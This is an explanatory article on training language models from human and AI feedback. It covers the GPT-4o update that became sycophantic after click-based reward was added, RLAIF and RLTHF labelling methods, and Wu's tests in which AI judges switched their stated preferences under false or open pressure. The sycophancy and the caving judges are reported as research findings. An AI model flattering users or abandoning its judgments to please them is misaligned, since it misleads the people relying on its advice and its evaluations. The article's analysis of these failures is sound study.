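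OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. How the model behaves depends on the weight of each signal. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

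OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user plans to quit their job without any savings, and the reward is a weighted average of two signals.

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Reward from clicks | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total if clicks count for 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Total if clicks count for 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

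The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one once clicks count for more than a third of the total. At 25%, the frank answer still scores higher, but if another change to the training halves the gap in the primary reward, from 0.20 to 0.10, the flattering answer does. Two changes that are harmless separately can therefore make training favor the flattering answer when combined.

A click also contains less information than a comparison. The user sees only one answer, so a thumbs-up doesn't show whether they would have preferred a more candid one.

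### Why the tests missed it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations. The results looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the evaluation results and user data were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

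The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which favoured the same agreeable answers as the new training signal. A test can't detect a bias it shares with the training, and the same problem arose when AI judges scored models using the rubrics those models were trained on.

Paying people doesn't remove this bias. Kirk and colleagues trained a small language model on the paid ratings in PRISM, and it became more sycophantic, more likely to seek a relationship with the user, and wordier. The 530 returning participants preferred it to the original model, so people reward these traits in short conversations, whatever the long-term effects.

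OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the update, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give hands-on testing more influence, and block a release over bad behaviour even when user trials looked good.

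OpenAI made these promises within days of withdrawing the update and didn't explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is difficult to measure because someone who quits their job on bad advice is unlikely to return six months later to rate the response.

### How an AI model compares two answers

An AI label is a judgment from an AI model in place of a person. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe a typical procedure:

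1. The program gives a language model some instructions, a request and two numbered answers.
2. It asks the model to explain which answer is better.
3. It adds the explanation to the text, asks for a final choice, and reads off the probabilities that the model will reply "1" or "2".
4. It repeats the process with the answers in the opposite order and averages the results.

The last step is necessary because models, especially small ones, tend to favour an answer because of its position. Suppose the model gives answer A an 80% probability of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. The reward model learns from the average, 60%, whereas a single human choice would record only a win or a loss.

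Lee and colleagues trained one chatbot on AI labels and another on human labels, then asked people to judge the results.

| | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the original model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the original model's | 63% | 64% |
| Answers judged harmless (original model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When people directly compared summaries and helpful answers from a chatbot trained on human labels and one trained on AI labels, they showed no significant preference for either chatbot. Combining both kinds of label worked no better than human labels alone. Even an AI judge no larger than the chatbot it was training clearly improved the chatbot's summaries.

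AI labels have also become much cheaper relative to human ones.

| Source | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | 67 cents | 6 cents |
| Banerjee and colleagues, 2026 | $1.30 to $1.55 | 1 to 2 cents |
| Lambert, 2026 | $1 or more | under 1 cent |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, 2026 (hate speech) | 8.3 cents | 0.1 cents |

The last row comes from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, in which GPT-5.2 labelled almost 26,000 TikTok comments for $28. People had labelled 5,000 for $416.

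### Why more AI labels don't remove bias

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the reverse. Liu and colleagues explain that AI labels replace the probability that a person would choose option A with the probability that an AI model would. Collecting more AI labels gives a better estimate of the model's probability, which may differ from the person's.

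Liu and colleagues mention work from 2026 on combining many AI labels with a few human ones. For example, suppose an AI judge prefers the more detailed answer in 70% of a very large set of pairs, while people would prefer it in 60%. A developer can ask people about 500 of the pairs, measure the ten-point difference, and subtract it from the AI judge's 70%.

The less often the AI and the people disagree, the more this simple correction helps. If they disagree on 15% of pairs, 500 human labels used this way give as precise an estimate as about 860 used alone. If they disagree on 25%, the correction is no more precise than ignoring the AI labels. More complex methods can do better, but they also need human labels to measure the bias.

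### Asking people only about the doubtful cases

Developers can also choose which comparisons to send to people. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Microsoft for finding comparisons that an AI has probably mislabelled. GPT-4o first labels every comparison. A reward model trained on those labels learns the patterns that most of them follow, so a label that conflicts with those patterns is suspect.

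The program sorts the pairs by score gap, which is the reward model's score for the answer GPT-4o chose minus its score for the answer GPT-4o rejected. The gaps below are invented.

| Score gap | What it suggests | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| +2.7 | The label is probably right | Keeps it |
| +0.2 | The label is doubtful | Leaves it out for now |
| −0.4 | The label may well be wrong | Asks a person |
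| −2.7 | The label is almost certainly wrong | Reverses it |

The program works on a random quarter of the data, and in each round people label another 4% of that quarter. It normally counts each human label four times and trains a new reward model on these and the more trustworthy AI labels. After the final round, the reward model relabels the full dataset.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on Bai and colleagues' conversations and on summaries of Reddit posts. Accuracy is agreement with human labels on new pairs. The win rate is how often another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the trained chatbot's answers over the original chatbot's.

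| | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of human labels used | 6% | 7% |
| Accuracy, AI labels only | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy, RLTHF | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate, AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate, same number of human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate, RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate, human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The improvement depended on both having human labels and using them well. In a test on the conversations, with initial labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% in five rounds, but only to 75.7% without any human labels. It reached only 75.8% when the program used human labels but neither gave them extra weight nor left out doubtful AI labels.

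However, Xu and colleagues took the human labels in this experiment from existing datasets instead of collecting new ones. They thought many of these labels were wrong, so they trained a reward model on all of them and reversed the ones that didn't match its predictions (25% of the labels for conversations and 20% of those for summaries). They treated the resulting labels as the right answers throughout.

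This probably makes the method look more efficient than it would be in practice. The reward model that corrected the 6% of labels the program "bought" had learned from the whole dataset, including the other 94%. A developer starting without a labelled dataset would get uncorrected answers to difficult questions, on which people often contradict themselves.

The saving would still be large with some extra costs. The conversation dataset has about 161,000 comparisons, which would cost $209,000 to label at $1.30 each. Paying people to label 6% of them would cost about $12,600, or about $38,000 with three people per comparison. The AI labels would add a few thousand dollars.

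A more serious weakness is that the method looks for labels that break the general pattern. If GPT-4o consistently prefers answers with headings, the reward model will learn to prefer them too. Those labels will then look trustworthy, so people will check very few of them. People do review some of the most trusted pairs, but less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 conversations. That is enough to reveal a general failure but could easily miss a bias that affects one pair in a hundred.

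### Telling an AI judge that it chose the other answer

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) also tested whether AI judges stand by their choices, adapting the experiment in which people had reported only 9% of swapped choices. Fifteen AI models each compared 200 pairs of answers and explained their choices. Wu then told each model that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate.

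Nine of the models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. In an early trial, DeepSeek-V3 praised one answer for steering the conversation towards practical steps. After Wu presented the other answer as its choice, it praised that answer instead and called the same steps a confusing tangent.

Most of the models seem to have done much better than people, but the text they were processing still contained their first choice and the reasons for it, while Wu's human participants couldn't look back. When Wu had the models state their first choice without giving reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still noticed the false statement almost every time.

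Wu also tried open pressure. This time Wu correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, but said the other was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median model switched to the other answer 91% of the time. This figure covers thirteen models because a coding error affected the test for the other two.

A judge may be right to give way when a person says they prefer the other answer, because that is evidence about what people prefer. Developers who collect AI labels don't normally argue with the judge, so a program that asks each question once would avoid this problem. But a judge that gives way so readily can't serve as an independent check on a developer's opinion. Instructions that hint at the expected answer might have a similar effect, though Wu didn't test this. The fifteen models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, but none of the strongest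 models of late 2026.

### Letting an AI ask the questions

An AI model can also interview people about their preferences. The flight-booking program needed a list of attributes in advance, but a language model can choose its questions as the conversation develops. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes instructions for a simple interviewer. The interviewer asks one question at a time about how the person wants information presented, and offers easy ways to answer, such as a scale from 1 to 5. It then writes a profile for another AI model to use. The profile must leave out anything the person has no strong preference about, which should help avoid recording opinions that people don't have.

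The form of a question affects how much effort it takes to answer. In *ProCompNav* (2026), 20 people helped a program work out which object they had in mind. They took a median of 2.7 seconds to answer a yes-or-no question and 9.3 seconds to answer an open-ended one, and all 20 preferred the yes-or-no questions. But a yes or no conveys less information. A person can answer about 3.4 yes-or-no questions in the time one open-ended answer takes, and those answers can distinguish at most about eleven possibilities. A one-word answer to an open-ended question, such as the object's colour, might distinguish as many. Questions about values would probably take longer, since people don't always know the answer in advance.

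Interviews can be short, but their success depends on the subject. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tested whether several models could discover a user's preferences through conversation. With three preferences to find, the models succeeded about 90% of the time in conversations about medical care but only 20% to 50% of the time in those about shopping. Only about a third of the cases took six or more turns.

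Knowing what someone says they want may also do little to predict what they will choose. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (October 2026) tried to predict how people would rank AI answers. A formula that used no information about the individual ranked 65.6% of pairs correctly. The study also tested several kinds of personal information, including people's stated priorities, their own wishes and which AI models they had liked before. In direct comparisons, the choice among these kinds changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Knowing which models a person had liked in other conversations improved accuracy by only 0.13 points, which could be chance. A more flexible formula with no personal information improved it by 1.1 points.

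Similarly, when Kirk and colleagues trained a chatbot on each participant's own earlier ratings, people liked it only slightly better than one trained on everyone's ratings together.

### Do models already know what people value?

These results support the view that developers need few human answers. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people like, fear and disapprove of. Lee and colleagues' AI judge trained chatbots as well as human raters did, and GPT-4o matched about three quarters of Xu and colleagues' corrected human labels before any training on them. If personal information also adds little, developers may need people mainly to settle a few difficult cases.

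In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a language model revises its answers to fit them. As Lambert explains, a model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better follows a given principle. The list is a few pages long and can replace many thousands of human comparisons.

All the evidence for this view comes from comparing AI models with people. This is a problem because when an AI judge disagrees with a human label, either could be wrong, and noisy labels can hide large differences between judges. If each human label is right 84% of the time, as estimated earlier for InstructGPT's raters, and mistakes are independent, different judges would score as follows.

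| AI judge | Agreement with one person's labels |
|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 70% |
| Right 90% of the time | 77% |
| Always right | 84% |
| Copies every human mistake | 100% |

The judge that copies people's mistakes gets the best score, although it is right less often than the judge in the second row. An AI judge that has learned to prefer flattering answers could therefore look more accurate than one that has learned what is good for people.

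The same problem affects the small gains from personal information. An accuracy of 65.6% may mean that people mostly share the same tastes and the formula has captured them, or that they rank answers so inconsistently that nothing could predict their choices much better. Only asking the same people the same questions again could distinguish between these explanations.

A small set of reliable human judgments is affordable. If five people judge each pair and each is independently right 84% of the time, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. At $1.30 per judgment, five judgments on each of 500 pairs cost $3,250. Checking AI judges against these majority votes would make it much easier to tell a good judge from a mediocre one. Majority voting would not correct a bias the raters share, though, such as a preference for flattering answers.

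Kirk and colleagues show why such checks are necessary. They had GPT-4o play each of their 530 participants and repeat the experiment. The simulated users ranked the four chatbots in the same overall order as the real participants, but predicted individual judgments far less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. They also talked about different topics, and an answer's position on the screen influenced them more. Without the real participants' data, the researchers couldn't have known which simulated results to trust.

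### When an AI can stand in for a person

Even a perfectly accurate AI judge might not be an acceptable substitute for human raters, depending on why the developer is asking people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In the extension role, they apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers can overrule them freely. In the evidence role, their answers help establish facts, including facts about what a community believes. In the authority role, they have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public, even if the designers disagree.

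The first three columns below use Coyne's distinctions and examples. The last applies them to AI labels.

| Role | Question | Whose judgment counts | Can an AI stand in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | The designers' | Yes, if the designers check a sample |
| Evidence about facts | Is this dose of medicine correct? | Anyone's who knows | Yes, where it is more accurate than the available raters |
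| Evidence about opinions | Is it offensive to repeat this song lyric? | The community's | Only as a prediction, checked against a representative sample |
| Authority | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | The public's | No |

RLTHF suits the first row well because Xu and colleagues intended it for companies that want a model adapted to their own needs, and such a company can settle the doubtful cases itself.

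In the last row, an AI judge needs more than accuracy. Even a perfect prediction of an election result wouldn't give the winner a right to govern. On Coyne's account, raters get their authority from being a representative or randomly chosen group whose decisions the developer has agreed to accept. An AI model that predicts those decisions meets neither condition. Coyne is less strict than this and allows that AI labels might in some sense draw on the authority model, depending on what the AI bases its judgments on.

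The role also determines how to check the answers. Coyne argues that developers shouldn't expect raters who represent the public to agree, because the public disagrees. It still matters whether each rater would give the same answer again, because an answer chosen at random doesn't reflect anyone's view.

The GPT-4o update shows how evidence of what users like can be confused with authority over the model. If the users in the trial had been entitled to decide the model's personality, their approval would have been a good reason to keep the update. OpenAI instead treated their clicks as evidence, and concluded that it had misread them. This was reasonable, because people click a thumbs-up to say they liked an answer, not to decide how a chatbot should treat hundreds of millions of others.

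Coyne warns that developers may claim to follow the public's judgment while keeping control themselves. Constitutional AI carries this risk if the developer writes the principles, because the AI then mostly extends the developer's judgment. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group of the public chooses the principles and an AI applies them. This leaves the public some authority, but the group would still need to see how the AI applies the principles to real answers, as with OpenAI's Model Spec.
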